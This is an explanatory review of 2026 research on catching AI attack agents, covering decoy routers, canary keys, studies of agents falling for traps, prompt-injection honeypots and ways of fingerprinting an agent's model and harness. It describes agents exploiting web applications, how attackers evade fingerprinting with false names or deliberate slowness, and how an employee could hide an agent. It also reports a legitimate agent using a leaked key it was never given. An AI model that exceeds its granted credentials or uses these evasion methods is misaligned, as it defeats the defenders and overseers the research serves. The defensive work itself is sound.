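*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to protect the real application even if an agent finds a working attack. Once a visitor reveals itself as an attacker, the system sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, which has the same flaws but contains fake secrets. Moving attackers to a copy goes back to at least 2005, but this version uses language models to plan the decoys.

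Before the application goes live, Claude Opus 4.8 reads its source code and lists up to ten places an attacker is likely to try. A second agent, running on the same model, uses the list to plan decoy pages, fake addresses and honeytokens. Automatic checks then make sure the decoys don't interfere with the real application. The planning typically costs a little over $2 and takes 7 to 16 minutes per application.

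During an attack, a conventional program called a router decides where each request goes. It treats visitors as suspects if they send something that resembles an attack or request many missing pages in a short time. If a visitor opens a decoy, uses a honeytoken or attacks one of the predicted weak points, the router treats them as a confirmed attacker and sends that request and all their later ones to the copy.

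Roh and colleagues tested the system first against Claude Opus 4.8 and then against ARTEX, a program that criminals and spies used in real intrusions in 2026. ARTEX ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each attacker had one counted run per task with the decoys and one without.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no decoys | Real application compromised, with decoys and router | Copy exploited instead |
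|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 CVE-Bench tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The first row is the weakest evidence because Roh and colleagues developed the decoys using that attacker and those tasks. The new tasks are a better test. In the second row, only 31 of the 40 tasks had a valid run with decoys. Seven of the other nine were invalid because ARTEX used a forbidden web tool, but it didn't compromise the real application in those seven either. Across both sets, ARTEX had a valid run with decoys on 30 tasks that it had solved without them. It compromised the real application in none of those 30 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the true compromise rate that extends up to 11.6%.

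The last column shows that the system often diverted a working attack from the real application instead of preventing it, so it has to identify the attacker before the attack succeeds. The router usually confirmed that ARTEX was an attacker after five or six requests, in less than half a minute, but any attack that succeeds before then affects the real application. The source code analysis helps to catch attackers early, but it identified the vulnerable component in only 22 of 39 CVE-Bench plans. In the other cases that mattered, the system still detected ARTEX when it touched a decoy or attacked another predicted weak point. In one of these cases, ARTEX sent over 31,000 requests, all to a page that didn't exist, before it opened a decoy. An attacker that explored less and went straight to a flaw the analysis hadn't predicted might get through.

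An expanded version used a language model to add decoys during the attack and gave the router stricter rules. It reduced Opus's compromises from five to one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.22). ARTEX's compromises were already at zero. Adding decoys during the attack was important for AgentSnare, which has to keep the agent interested, but it should matter much less once a router controls where the agent's requests go.

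Roh and colleagues didn't compare their system with a router that blocks confirmed attackers. Blocking would be cheaper, because the company wouldn't have to maintain a second copy of each application, and it might protect the real one just as well. But an attacker sent to a copy may not realise anything has changed. In 30 of 110 valid runs with decoys, including those of the expanded version, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine. Whether that is worth the extra cost depends on how much the company wants to study or mislead its attackers. Either approach fails if the attacker can return under a new identity. In the tests the router always knew which requests came from the attacker, but on the internet it would have to rely on something like a network address or login session, which an attacker can change.

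Roh and colleagues and the developers of the other systems ran their experiments on test machines and strictly limited the agents' time or tool calls. A company network has many more services, so an agent would have more chances to touch a decoy but also more real weaknesses to find. The tests also mostly left out ordinary users. The AgentTrap researchers, for example, still plan to measure whether their system interferes with legitimate users.

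Roh and colleagues ran a harmless program that followed links through each application. In 117 runs, the router never confirmed the program as an attacker, although it twice marked it as a suspect because one application had many broken links. But the program didn't log in, search or upload anything, all of which ordinary customers do. The router also never moves anyone back to the real application, so a customer mistaken for an attacker could keep placing orders in the copy, and the company would never receive them.

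## When agents ignore decoys and harmless agents take them

A decoy might catch harmless visitors, including customers and the company's own AI agents. An attacking agent can find what it wants before it reaches a decoy. The usual case for decoys assumes that legitimate processes stay away from them and that intruders come across them. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested both assumptions on agents in four small studies.

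The target was a mock service that held synthetic records and released them only to a client with a valid key. Ghifiardi gave it one weakness, a debug page that revealed the real key. The attacker was a language model that could only send web requests to the service and submit an answer.

### A real key beside the decoys

In the first study, Ghifiardi left the leak open and added two decoys: a backup file containing a canary key and an old internal interface listed in the service's documentation. The model, with 9.7 billion parameters, was small enough to run on a local machine. It had one session without decoys, one with fixed decoys, and one with decoys that would have led it through endless pages of results.

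In both sessions with decoys, the agent read the real key on the debug page and exported the records. This took six requests and about a minute. The agent never touched a decoy, so it triggered no alert. In the session without decoys, it also found the key but kept trying the wrong address for the export until its time ran out. Ghifiardi attributes that failure to the model's limited ability.

The two successful sessions probably amount to one observation. They used the same random seed, the same number of requests and the same amount of text, and the second set of decoys would have behaved differently only if the agent had opened one. Luck could also explain the result. Suppose that an agent tries equally tempting leads in random order. If there are *w* real weaknesses and *m* decoys, the chance that it reaches a weakness before any decoy is

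*w* / (*w* + *m*).

With one leak and two decoys, an agent choosing at random would pick the leak one time in three, so the session doesn't show that the agent preferred it. But the session does show that an attacker can succeed without exploring, and such an attacker doesn't have to touch decoys beside its path. Ghifiardi concludes that decoys should be placed where the attacker has to look.

Larger models rarely went undetected in a setting with more decoys. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, summarises tests in which Tracebit had ten frontier models attack a practice Amazon cloud account 951 times. In 95.9% of the runs that gained administrator rights, a canary raised an alert before the attack succeeded. The median warning came eight minutes before the attacker's first critical action. Tracebit sells these canaries and ran the tests itself, and a company that knows its own network less well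 than Tracebit knew the test account might get less warning.

### Closing the leak and baiting it

In the second study, Ghifiardi put the bait, a canary key, where the leak had been. A model with 4 billion parameters attacked the service 20 times under each of three conditions. If a client used the canary key, a gateway in front of the service refused all of that client's requests for the next 15 minutes.

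| Condition | What the debug page returned | Sessions with records exported | Sessions with attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | "Not found" | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened, with a canary | A canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the one canary session without a cut-off, the agent read the debug page but then presented a key that the gateway didn't recognise. It spent its remaining turns on a page that didn't exist.

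Each baseline session had a matching session under each of the other two conditions, with the same task and random seed. Ghifiardi compared the pairs with McNemar's test, which counts only pairs with different outcomes. All 20 pairs of baseline and canary sessions differed in the same direction. If the defences had made no difference, the probability of a result that lopsided would be 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about two in a million. No pair of hardened and canary sessions differed.

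The hardened condition makes this study useful because it shows that removing the real key was enough to stop the attacks. Without that comparison, the canary would seem to have stopped all 20. The canary's contribution was to identify the attacking client and get it cut off, which a "not found" page can't do.

However, the study could not detect whether the canary prevented any additional exports. The service had only one planted weakness, so no exports were left to prevent after Ghifiardi closed it. If the service had contained another flaw that took the agent several minutes to find, the cut-off might have come before the agent found it. In practice, companies seldom know whether they have closed every flaw. The sample was also small, and seeing no exports in 20 sessions is consistent with a true export rate of up to 16.1%.

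The 19 cut-offs also need careful interpretation, because Ghifiardi told the agent which pages to check and where to request the export. The study therefore measured whether a small model would use a key found on a page it had been told to check. An attacker without those directions might never open the debug page.

An alert on its own prevents very little. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports later tests of seven models in which the agents still reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs with ordinary canaries in place. When Tracebit added nine kinds of lure meant to influence the agents' decisions, that fell to 13 of 70 runs. AgentSnare and the router built by Roh and colleagues also protected applications with unfixed flaws, so some forms of deception can prevent attacks. But a company that knows about a leak should close it first. It can then put a canary in the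 same place at little extra cost, and keep diversion for flaws it hasn't found or can't yet fix.

### Agents that recognise a trap and attack it anyway

A decoy on the attacker's path could still fail if the agent recognised it and stayed away. Prinos, Brush and Denton tested this in *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026). Their employer, the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises the study in the white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026). The researchers showed 21 language models 174 samples of what an intruder might find, such as file listings and web server logs. The models had to mark the lines they would attack and the lines that looked like traps. An earlier study had asked 47 human red-teamers the same kind of questions.

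The models fell for the traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the people. They were also better at finding real weaknesses (77.6% against 44%), so general incompetence doesn't explain the difference. When a model mentioned a trap in its written reasoning, it went on to attack 73.4% of the time and avoided the trap 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in 10%, but the two models fell for traps at similar rates, 73% and 68%. Across all 21 models, the correlation between recognising traps and falling for them was close to zero.

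Some of this gap may come from how the researchers counted recognition. In one of the white paper's examples, Kimi K2.5 identified two lines as bait and then attacked a different line, which was also a trap but which it apparently hadn't recognised. In another, Opus 4.8 wrote that nothing looked like deliberate bait. A third example fits the claim better, because Opus 4.7 considered that an ancient version number might belong to a honeypot and decided it was "worth probing" anyway.

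Attacking a suspected trap was a sensible answer in a questionnaire, where doing so has no consequences. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that each model gave a single reply to a fixed prompt, with no tools or memory. On a real network, an attacker that guesses wrong could lose its access, so an agent that has to act on its answers may be more careful.

Roh and colleagues found a similar pattern in complete attacks on practice applications. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 runs, and in five of those its report also called another item a decoy or trap. In one of the five, ARTEX labelled an administrator's password a decoy because the login failed, then reported the planted key from the same file as real. It seems to have assessed each item separately, without taking into account who had written the file. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted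 a planted secret in 80 runs, but it also had a different harness and instructions, which may partly explain the difference.

Warnings also seem to have more effect in live attacks than in the questionnaire, where suspicion barely changed what the models did. hrbrmstr notes that Tracebit sharply reduced agents' success by telling them that decoys might be present. This may be because suspicion makes a live agent abandon real targets along with fake ones. In Tracebit's later tests, four models reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs, but in 2 of 40 when a forged security report labelled real targets as canaries.

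Attackers can also benefit from warning their agents about decoys, though. Pasquini and colleagues note in *Say Shibboleth* that attack agents told what to look for recognise many common honeypots. Tracebit, which sells decoys, also says that more capable models are harder to deceive. The high rates of contact with decoys in 2026 may therefore not last.

So far, the questionnaire supports using decoys for detection more than for distraction. In *Hacking the Hackers*, nearby traps reduced people's attacks on real weaknesses by 22% but had no statistically significant effect on the models, which tended to mark both the traps and the real weaknesses. Horizon3.ai advises companies to make bait obvious and plant it widely, since models took conspicuous passwords and keys at least 83% of the time. However, Horizon3.ai does not account for a client company's own agents, which may run on the same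 models.

### From a decoy login to a refused request

Ghifiardi's third study tested whether a decoy alert could cut off one client without affecting others. It ran on Google Cloud with OpenCanary, an open-source honeypot, and followed a fixed series of checks. Ghifiardi gave the attacking client a valid key so that only the alert could make the gateway refuse it.

1. The client exported records with its valid key, as any authorised client could.
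2. It logged in to the honeypot, which sent an alert.
3. A small program confirmed that the alert came from the real honeypot, removed the submitted password and signed the message.
4. The gateway checked the signature and age of the message, then blocked that client.
5. The client tried the same key again, and the gateway refused it.

The first refusal came no more than 303 milliseconds after the login began. A separate legitimate client then made 100 requests, all of which succeeded. The gateway also rejected a forged alert, a replayed alert and an attempt by the blocked client to disguise its address. The system passed all 14 checks. The 303-millisecond figure comes from a single run, although an earlier version took 266 milliseconds.

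In this case, a decoy can prevent harm that hardening would not. Closing the leak does not stop an attacker who already has a valid key, but the block stopped this client from using that key. However, the script made the client log in to the honeypot, and a real attacker with a valid key might have no reason to do so.

Enforcement is unlikely to cause most of the delay. In the first study, the agent took about ten seconds per request, so an enforcement delay of a third of a second would leave it little time to act. The wait for an agent to take a decoy is much longer. In one engagement of the fourth study, three attacking agents lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the service gave them the canary key. An attacker with another working key could have copied the records by then.

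### When the company's own agent takes the bait

In the fourth study, Ghifiardi sent groups of attacking agents and one legitimate agent to the service. Each agent had its own signed identity, so the gateway could block one without blocking the rest. The study had four engagements, one of each kind.

| Engagement | What controlled the agents | Attackers cut off | What happened to the legitimate agent |
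|---|---|---|---|
| A | A fixed script | 4 | It exported records normally |
| B | The 4-billion-parameter model | 4 of 5 | It used the canary key and lost access |
| C | The 9.7-billion-parameter model | 0 of 5 | It ran out of time |
| D | The 9.7-billion-parameter model | 3 of 5 | It saw the canary key but didn't use it |

No attacker exported any real records, but the decoys were only part of the reason. In C, the agents shared one computer and managed about five turns each before their time ran out. In D, all 90 export requests went to an address that didn't exist.

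The legitimate agent's behaviour in B is the more important result. The agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debug page, found what looked like a leaked key, and used that instead. The gateway cut it off as though it were an attacker. Ghifiardi doesn't establish why the agent used the bait, and a larger model might not have used it.

The agent took the decoy key even though it didn't need it. Because an agent chooses its own steps, defenders can't count on it to leave such a key alone, as they largely could with older software that did only what programmers had written.

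Still, the alert wasn't entirely false. The agent had tried a key that nobody had given it, and a company would probably want to know about that even without an intruder. It would be reasonable to conclude that the agent had strayed from its instructions, but not that someone had broken in. A canary key can therefore help with two of the cases a defender must notice, intrusions and straying agents, provided that whoever reads the alert doesn't assume which one it is.

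Decoys that react to less deliberate contact are harder to interpret. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) studied agents with permission to break into practice web applications and recover a hidden string of text. The researchers added 14 traps, one at a time, to the applications' normal pages without telling the agents that any existed. One trap, for example, was a note giving the address of a fake administration area. They counted a run as taking the bait if the agent made at least one request to a decoy page or used a honeytoken.

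| Model | Runs that took the bait | Solved after taking it | Solved without taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |

DeepSeek fell for decoys most often but was no less successful afterwards. GPT-OSS spent a median of about 14 steps on decoy pages, compared with roughly four for the others, and usually failed. Part of that gap may arise because an agent that is already struggling explores more and is more likely to open a decoy. But the decoys also reduced success. In a typical comparison with the same task without a decoy, the two most harmful kinds eliminated between half and two thirds of GPT-OSS's successes. Even when agents succeeded, they typically needed about 20 more turns.

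These agents were doing what Golinelli and colleagues had asked, and exploring an advertised page is a normal part of that job. If an attacker used the same models for the same kind of exploration, its agents would presumably open the decoys about as often, so an alert would be almost no help in telling whether an agent had permission to be there. Security testing is close to the worst case for decoys, though, because an agent with a different job, such as processing invoices, has no reason to look for administration pages. The study also covered only web exercises, with five runs for each combination of model, task and trap.

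Even if harmless agents rarely use decoys, false alerts could far outnumber real ones. The company in the earlier example has 100,000 agent runs a month, 20 of them harmful. Suppose a canary key catches 19 of the 20. If one harmless run in 100,000 uses the key, the company gets about one false alert a month, and 95% of its alerts are real. If one harmless run in 1,000 uses it, the company gets about 100 false alerts, and only 16% of its alerts are real. One mistaken agent in Ghifiardi's small study is too little evidence to tell which rate is more realistic. Planting conspicuous keys everywhere, as Horizon3.ai recommends, could catch more attackers but also cause more false alerts.

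A company can estimate how often its own agents take decoys by running them on ordinary tasks in a test environment that contains the decoys. If the invoice agent keeps picking up a canary key, the company can move the key out of the agent's reach or tell the agent to use only the credentials it was given. Excluding the agent from the alerts would be riskier, because an attacker who hijacked it would not trigger them either.

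Ghifiardi limits the harm from mistaken alerts by having the gateway block only the client that used the bait, and end the block after 15 minutes. If the company in the example had 100 false alerts a month, its agents would lose a total of 25 hours. That would be a nuisance for an accounts department, but much less serious than having 100 agents stay blocked until someone investigates. Roh and colleagues likewise advise operators to expect some mistakes and keep a way to unblock a client.

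A narrow response requires knowing exactly which client took the decoy. If the gateway identifies clients by network address, it may block every client that shares that address. Blocking a shared account such as "svc-finance" also blocks everyone who uses it. An attacker can try again when a short block ends, so someone needs to examine the alert within those 15 minutes or extend the block.

Narrowness also protects the attacker's other agents. In engagement D, the gateway refused 58 later requests from the three agents it had caught, while the two attacking agents that hadn't used the canary kept their access.

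## Telling an AI agent from a person or a script

An alert from a decoy or a baseline shows what someone did, but it seldom shows whether that someone was a person, a fixed script or an AI agent. A security team may want to answer three separate questions:

1. Is the activity automated?
2. Is a language model choosing the steps?
3. Which model is it, and in which harness does it run?

The team has to act faster against an automated attack, because a program can try a stolen password on every server before an analyst has finished reading the alert. Whether the program uses a language model affects how it responds to being blocked. A script that can't find a file usually stops or carries on down its list, whereas an agent reads the error and tries another way. An agent may also act on false information in a decoy, which a script would ignore. The team can use the model's name to identify the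 vendor that may hold the account behind the attack, and knowing the harness can help it link attacks on different companies.

Identifying an AI agent does not show whether its activity is harmful. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) treat whether an agent is acting, whether it has stayed within its authorised limits, and whether it is malicious as separate questions. A company knows that its own invoice agent is automated and which model and harness it uses, but an outsider can still hijack the agent.

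### Harmless automation and false names

Automated traffic made up 53% of the web traffic that the security company Thales observed in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*. If bad bots account for 40% of all traffic, about a quarter of the automated traffic was harmless. A website that blocked all automated traffic would turn away search engines and, increasingly, customers' own agents.

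Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) describes one such case from Cequence, which sells bot protection. In September 2026, a large telecom carrier began to receive visits that appeared to come from an ordinary desktop browser. The visitors signed in, passed the second login check, read bills and put phones in shopping carts. A browser update revealed that they were automated. The carrier's human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but the share of this traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours, as it would if one operator had updated a fleet of browsers. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let them continue under monitoring.

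By contrast, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one week under the name of a popular AI agent, all from attackers trying stolen passwords in bulk. Every visit went to the sign-in page and failed. At both the carrier and the marketplace, the visitors' actions were a much better guide to harm than their claimed identity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports that 63% of the visits claiming to come from Perplexity's agents were searching for keys and configuration files. Cequence cautioned that this doesn't implicate Perplexity, since any bot can use the name.

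### Hidden instructions and a stopwatch

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes an early attempt to find AI agents among attackers on the open internet. Reworr and Volkov, who worked for Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, modified the Cowrie honeypot to imitate a poorly protected server that accepts remote logins. They ran it on ten internet addresses, gave some of these official-sounding names, and listed them on search engines that hackers use.

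The honeypot tested each visitor in up to three stages.

1. The login message or the output of a command contained a prompt injection, such as an instruction to run a made-up command called "cat8193". One version also asked for the name of the first US president. An ordinary script doesn't interpret such text, so it would not respond.
2. The honeypot measured the time before the response. In earlier tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.
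3. If a visitor obeyed, the honeypot asked about its original instructions.

Palisade counted a visitor that obeyed the injected instructions as a "potential" agent and one that also answered quickly as a "confirmed" agent. The injection separates agents from scripts, and the timing separates them from people. Timing alone can't identify an agent, because most of the ordinary bots that attacked the honeypot also responded in under 1.7 seconds.

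One visitor followed the instruction with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another also followed it but often waited more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov concluded that this was probably a person who had happened to comply. That conclusion is harder to defend now, because the agent in Ghifiardi's first study took about ten seconds per request and would have looked human by this test. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that an attacker can slow an agent down on purpose. A fast, sensible answer is still good evidence that the visitor isn't a person at a keyboard, but response time is of little use when the answer is slow.

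### Eight possible agents in eight million attempts

In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents, or roughly one agent per million attempts. This ratio does not measure the share of attacks that agents carry out.

The count of attempts mostly measures how often simple bots repeat themselves. On a later copy of the public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a single address accounts for 156,368 attempts. The count of agents includes only those that attacked a cheap-looking server, got far enough to read the injection and then obeyed it. It would miss an agent that recognised the injection, or a person who asked a chatbot for advice. Attackers with better agents may also prefer better targets. The eight cases are good evidence that some agents were attacking servers by January 2025, but they give almost no indication of how many.

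Later counts don't make the trend much clearer.

| Data up to | Attempts | Possible agents | Of these, confirmed by timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | Not stated |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| Early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

The 14 possible agents are 14 attempts from seven addresses. Two of the addresses differ only in their last digit, so there may have been no more than six attackers.

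The early 2026 figures, from Mittelsteadt and colleagues, show no new possible agents in more than four million further attempts. Few agents may have attacked the honeypot, or newer models may have stopped obeying its prompt injections. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues used the same style of injection to ask attacking agents for the names of their model and harness. None of 30 runs produced a true name, and every agent called the text a prompt injection during the attack. Some agents still sent a false or empty reply, so a trap that needs only some reaction might catch them.

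Security companies' reports don't reliably show what share of attacks use AI agents either. Google's threat analysts had not seen attackers use "fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets by September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Yet they described a criminal whose agents handled scanning and troubleshooting in a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. Any estimate depends heavily on how much human involvement an attack can have and still count as autonomous. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) argues that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can show, which is plausible because most victims have no way to recognise one.

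### Making an attacker write

An attacking agent may ignore an instruction but still fill in a form if it has to do so to reach its target. Pasquini and colleagues built decoys on this principle and called them shibboleth traps, after the biblical password that exposed strangers by how they pronounced it. One is a fake MCP server that offers the keys to an electricity company's substations.

1. The server refuses to open a session until the client names the model that it uses.
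2. When the client asks for the keys, the server first requests a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. Companies with strict audit rules often require such paperwork.
3. After the last text, the server hands over fake keys. The defender keeps the claimed name and the writing.

Some requests reveal more than others, and the researchers define a measure of this. For a request *g*, let *P* and *Q* be the probabilities with which two different attackers, each a combination of model and harness, give each possible answer. The measure is

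δ(*g*) = the average, over all such pairs, of ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|,

where the sum runs over every answer *x*. It is 0 if all attackers answer alike and 1 if their answers never overlap. Suppose that one model picks the username "admin" 70% of the time and "root" 30%, while another picks them 60% and 40% of the time. Then δ is 0.1, and a defender who sees one username and knows these figures can guess the right model only 55% of the time. A written risk assessment leaves far more room for differences. Nobody can calculate δ for free text, however, so the researchers estimated it by running simulated attacks and having another language model try to tell them apart.

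The researchers tested the traps on 15 models. The change desk, a second trap, asks for similar paperwork through a protocol that agents use to contact each other. The researchers' program identifies a model by its writing: it counts sequences of two to five characters and finds the known model whose average counts are closest. The table gives the share of runs in which each method named the right model when the test runs resembled the training runs.

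| Evidence used | Fake MCP server | Fake change desk |
|---|---|---|
| The name the agent gave | 88% | 90% |
| The agent's writing | 45% | 54% |
| The name if valid, otherwise the writing | 91% | 92% |

The combined method's accuracy stayed between 90% and 92% when the attackers used a harness or pursued a kind of task missing from the training runs. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time, so the writing is informative, but most of the accuracy comes from agents that give their own name.

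The models often give other names too. Of the 15 models, 13 claimed at some point to be a retired version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers therefore discard names on a list of common false ones and accept the first plausible name that remains. This raised the share of correct names from 76% to 89% across their traps.

An attacker can defeat this by instructing the agent to give a false name. When the researchers told six models to give a particular false name, the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The researchers could still identify the right model from its writing in 77% of those runs, compared with 81% without the instruction. That is impressive, although it comes from one trap and one type of task. The researchers then accepted a declared name only if it belonged to a model for which they had writing samples, and overall accuracy under the instruction rose to 79%.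 But all the false names in the test belonged to models outside their collection, so an attacker who used the name of one of the other 14 models in it would get past this check.

### How a harness gives itself away

The harness has little influence on an agent's prose, so another trap relies on differences in how harnesses handle tools. It imitates a system that installs updates on many machines, and its log leaks three passwords or tokens in different formats. Some harnesses hide part of anything that looks like a secret before the model reads it. Hermes Agent shortens two of the three, OpenClaw shortens a different pair, and OpenCode and Claude Code leave all three intact. If an agent tries to log in with a shortened secret, the way it was shortened reveals the agent's harness.

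The trap also delays one reply for 150 seconds and records when the harness stops waiting or lets the model continue. It then checks whether several requests arrive together or one after another.

This identified the right harness out of four candidates in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs, the answer came from a sign that only the harness could have produced, and those answers were always right. Most of the other answers relied on weaker signs. For example, a model can set its own time limit and make one harness look like another. Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran in Claude Code, so that part of the test can't fully separate the effects of the model from those of the harness. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) avoids this problem by running three open-source web agents on the same model.

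### When the right model is not on the list

A program that picks the closest of 15 models will name one of them even if the attacker uses a model outside that list or a person fills in the forms. The 92% therefore applies only when the defender knows that an agent is attacking and that its model is on the list.

Pasquini and colleagues describe an even higher figure from Trace, a study by Ediga and Chattopadhyay that identifies an agent's model family from the commands it runs on a honeypot. Trace named the right family in 98% of sessions, with seven models to choose from. However, each family had only one model, and all the agents attacked the same practice scenario with the same task. If 30% of real attackers used a model outside those seven, Trace would be right at most 69% of the time, even if the 98% held for the rest. Its wrong answers would look as definite as its correct ones.

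*Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study of agents that browse websites, handles this more realistically. In some tests, the researchers leave one agent out of the training data and check whether the classifier labels it "unknown". They also state that the website must first establish by other means that the visitor is automated.

A declared name can help a defender identify an unfamiliar model, because reading the name doesn't require earlier samples. In a small trial on the internet, the shibboleth traps recorded an attack by DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which the researchers had tested. Some attacks use more than one model, so no single name would be right. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a campaign in which DeepSeek did the scouting and Claude assessed weaknesses and ran the attack tools.

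An agent is easier to identify for anyone who can give it instructions. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes a method that has an agent copy ambiguous text into a tool call and identifies the model by how the agent repairs the resulting errors. A company could use this to check which model a supplier's agent runs on, but the victim of an attack couldn't use it because they can't choose the attacking agent's task.

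### Unsanctioned agents on company machines

If staff have installed an agent on a company laptop, the company can look directly for the agent's connection to a language model. This helps because Canale and Soulis found that rules based on behaviour alone can't tell an agent from its "behavioural twin".

Their own detector checks which service a program connects to. Windows keeps a temporary list of the domain names that programs have recently contacted, and the detector compares it with a catalogue of 184 entries for language model services. If a program contacts one of these services and has also started a shell, the detector reports a probable agent. It also searches for 39 known tools and reads their settings files, which can reveal an installed agent that isn't running.

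In their small test, the detector flagged no twins and usually found the agents, but this is weak evidence of how often it would raise false alarms in a large company. Even flagging none of the nine harmless workloads would be consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 30%.

The misses follow from the method. When a model provider shares its internet addresses with other services, the detector can recognise it only while Windows still has the name on its list, which is between one and five minutes. Since the detector normally runs once an hour, it would catch a single brief session less than 10% of the time. It also misses:

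- agents that finish before the next scan
- agents that reach their model through an unlisted relay
- agents inside the Linux system that Windows can run (WSL 2).

The main rule also misses an agent that edits files without starting a shell, so detecting one requires other evidence. An employee therefore has several ways to hide an agent.

Most employees probably have no such intention. Canale and Soulis cite a security company's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which about half the developers had installed at least one MCP server. With agents that common, finding one is very weak evidence of harm. Their detector shows the employee a notice to acknowledge and blocks nothing, which seems proportionate.

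Checking for connections to a language model might also catch some malware. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe LAMEHUG, a program that Russian state-sponsored attackers used against Ukrainian targets in 2025. It ran on the victim's machine and asked a language model for its next commands from there. If the attacker calls the model from another machine instead, the victim's machine receives only the commands and has no connection to a model that the check could detect.

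### Testing one attribution

Sysdig, a cloud security company, had only the attacker's commands as evidence when it attributed an intrusion to an agent in May 2026. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes how the attacker broke into a server through a known flaw in marimo, a tool for writing and running code, and copied two sets of Amazon cloud credentials. The attacker used these to fetch a login key for a second server, opened eight sessions there in 113 seconds, and copied an internal database. Clark, who directs Sysdig's threat research, attributes the activity after the break-in to an agent but does not name a model or harness.

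| What the attacker did | Why Clark attributes it to an agent | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied tables with likely names from an unidentified database | A model guessed the names from general knowledge | The attacker read them in a list requested eight seconds earlier |
| Sent a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do" | A model's planning leaked into its commands | A person wrote it |
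| Put separators between results and limited some to 30 or 40 lines | A model had to read the results | An automation tool had to read them |
| Reused a password from an earlier result | A model read it and chose the next step | A script extracted it |

Clark's argument about table names depends on whether the command requesting the list of names worked. The command as Clark prints it has conflicting quotation marks, so the database would have returned an error. If the attacker sent it that way, the names were guesses and Clark's argument is strong. If the error was introduced when Sysdig published the command, the attacker may have read the names from the list.

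The argument about speed is weaker. Clark writes that no person could have sent the comment from six addresses at "sub-second cadence", but he also says that a new block of commands arrived every ten seconds. The addresses changed because of a relay service, which would have changed them for a person too. Clark also says that the attack took under an hour, while his timeline covers about 69 minutes. He puts the gap between the theft of the cloud credentials and their first use at four minutes, but in the timeline it is over an hour. A pause that long would fit a person deciding what to do next at least as well as an agent.

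Clark accepts that a careful person might write commands with any one of the stylistic signs, and relies on the signs appearing together. But most of them occur because a program has to read the output, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. He also says that the attacker discarded error messages from every command, but the database commands he prints don't do this.

The style of the commands can at most show who wrote them, not who decided to run them. Someone who asked a chatbot for each command and pasted the answer would leave much the same traces. The best evidence against this is that the attacker used the database password about 13 seconds after the command that revealed it. A person would have to hurry to do that. A well-made script could do it easily, as Clark acknowledges, but would be less likely to contain the Chinese comment. An agent remains the most likely explanation,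 but the evidence doesn't justify Clark's certainty. In any case, the victim first had to cancel the stolen credentials and replace the login key.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) was more cautious about a case with better evidence. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) describes a visitor to one of AWS's decoy MCP servers. The visitor requested the list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading their descriptions, correctly used the one that supplied cloud credentials. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error and tried five ways to extract the fake data. About a quarter of the actions followed the previous one within half a second. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the visitor changed its strategy.

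AWS reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools and that a fixed script could not have called tools it didn't know. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) adds that the tools had no public documentation. Even so, AWS had only moderate confidence that this was an autonomous agent. The 348-millisecond reaction does not rule out a script, because one that searches tool descriptions for the word "credentials" could react just as fast. The long pauses before each change of plan are harder to explain unless something was reading the results and reconsidering.

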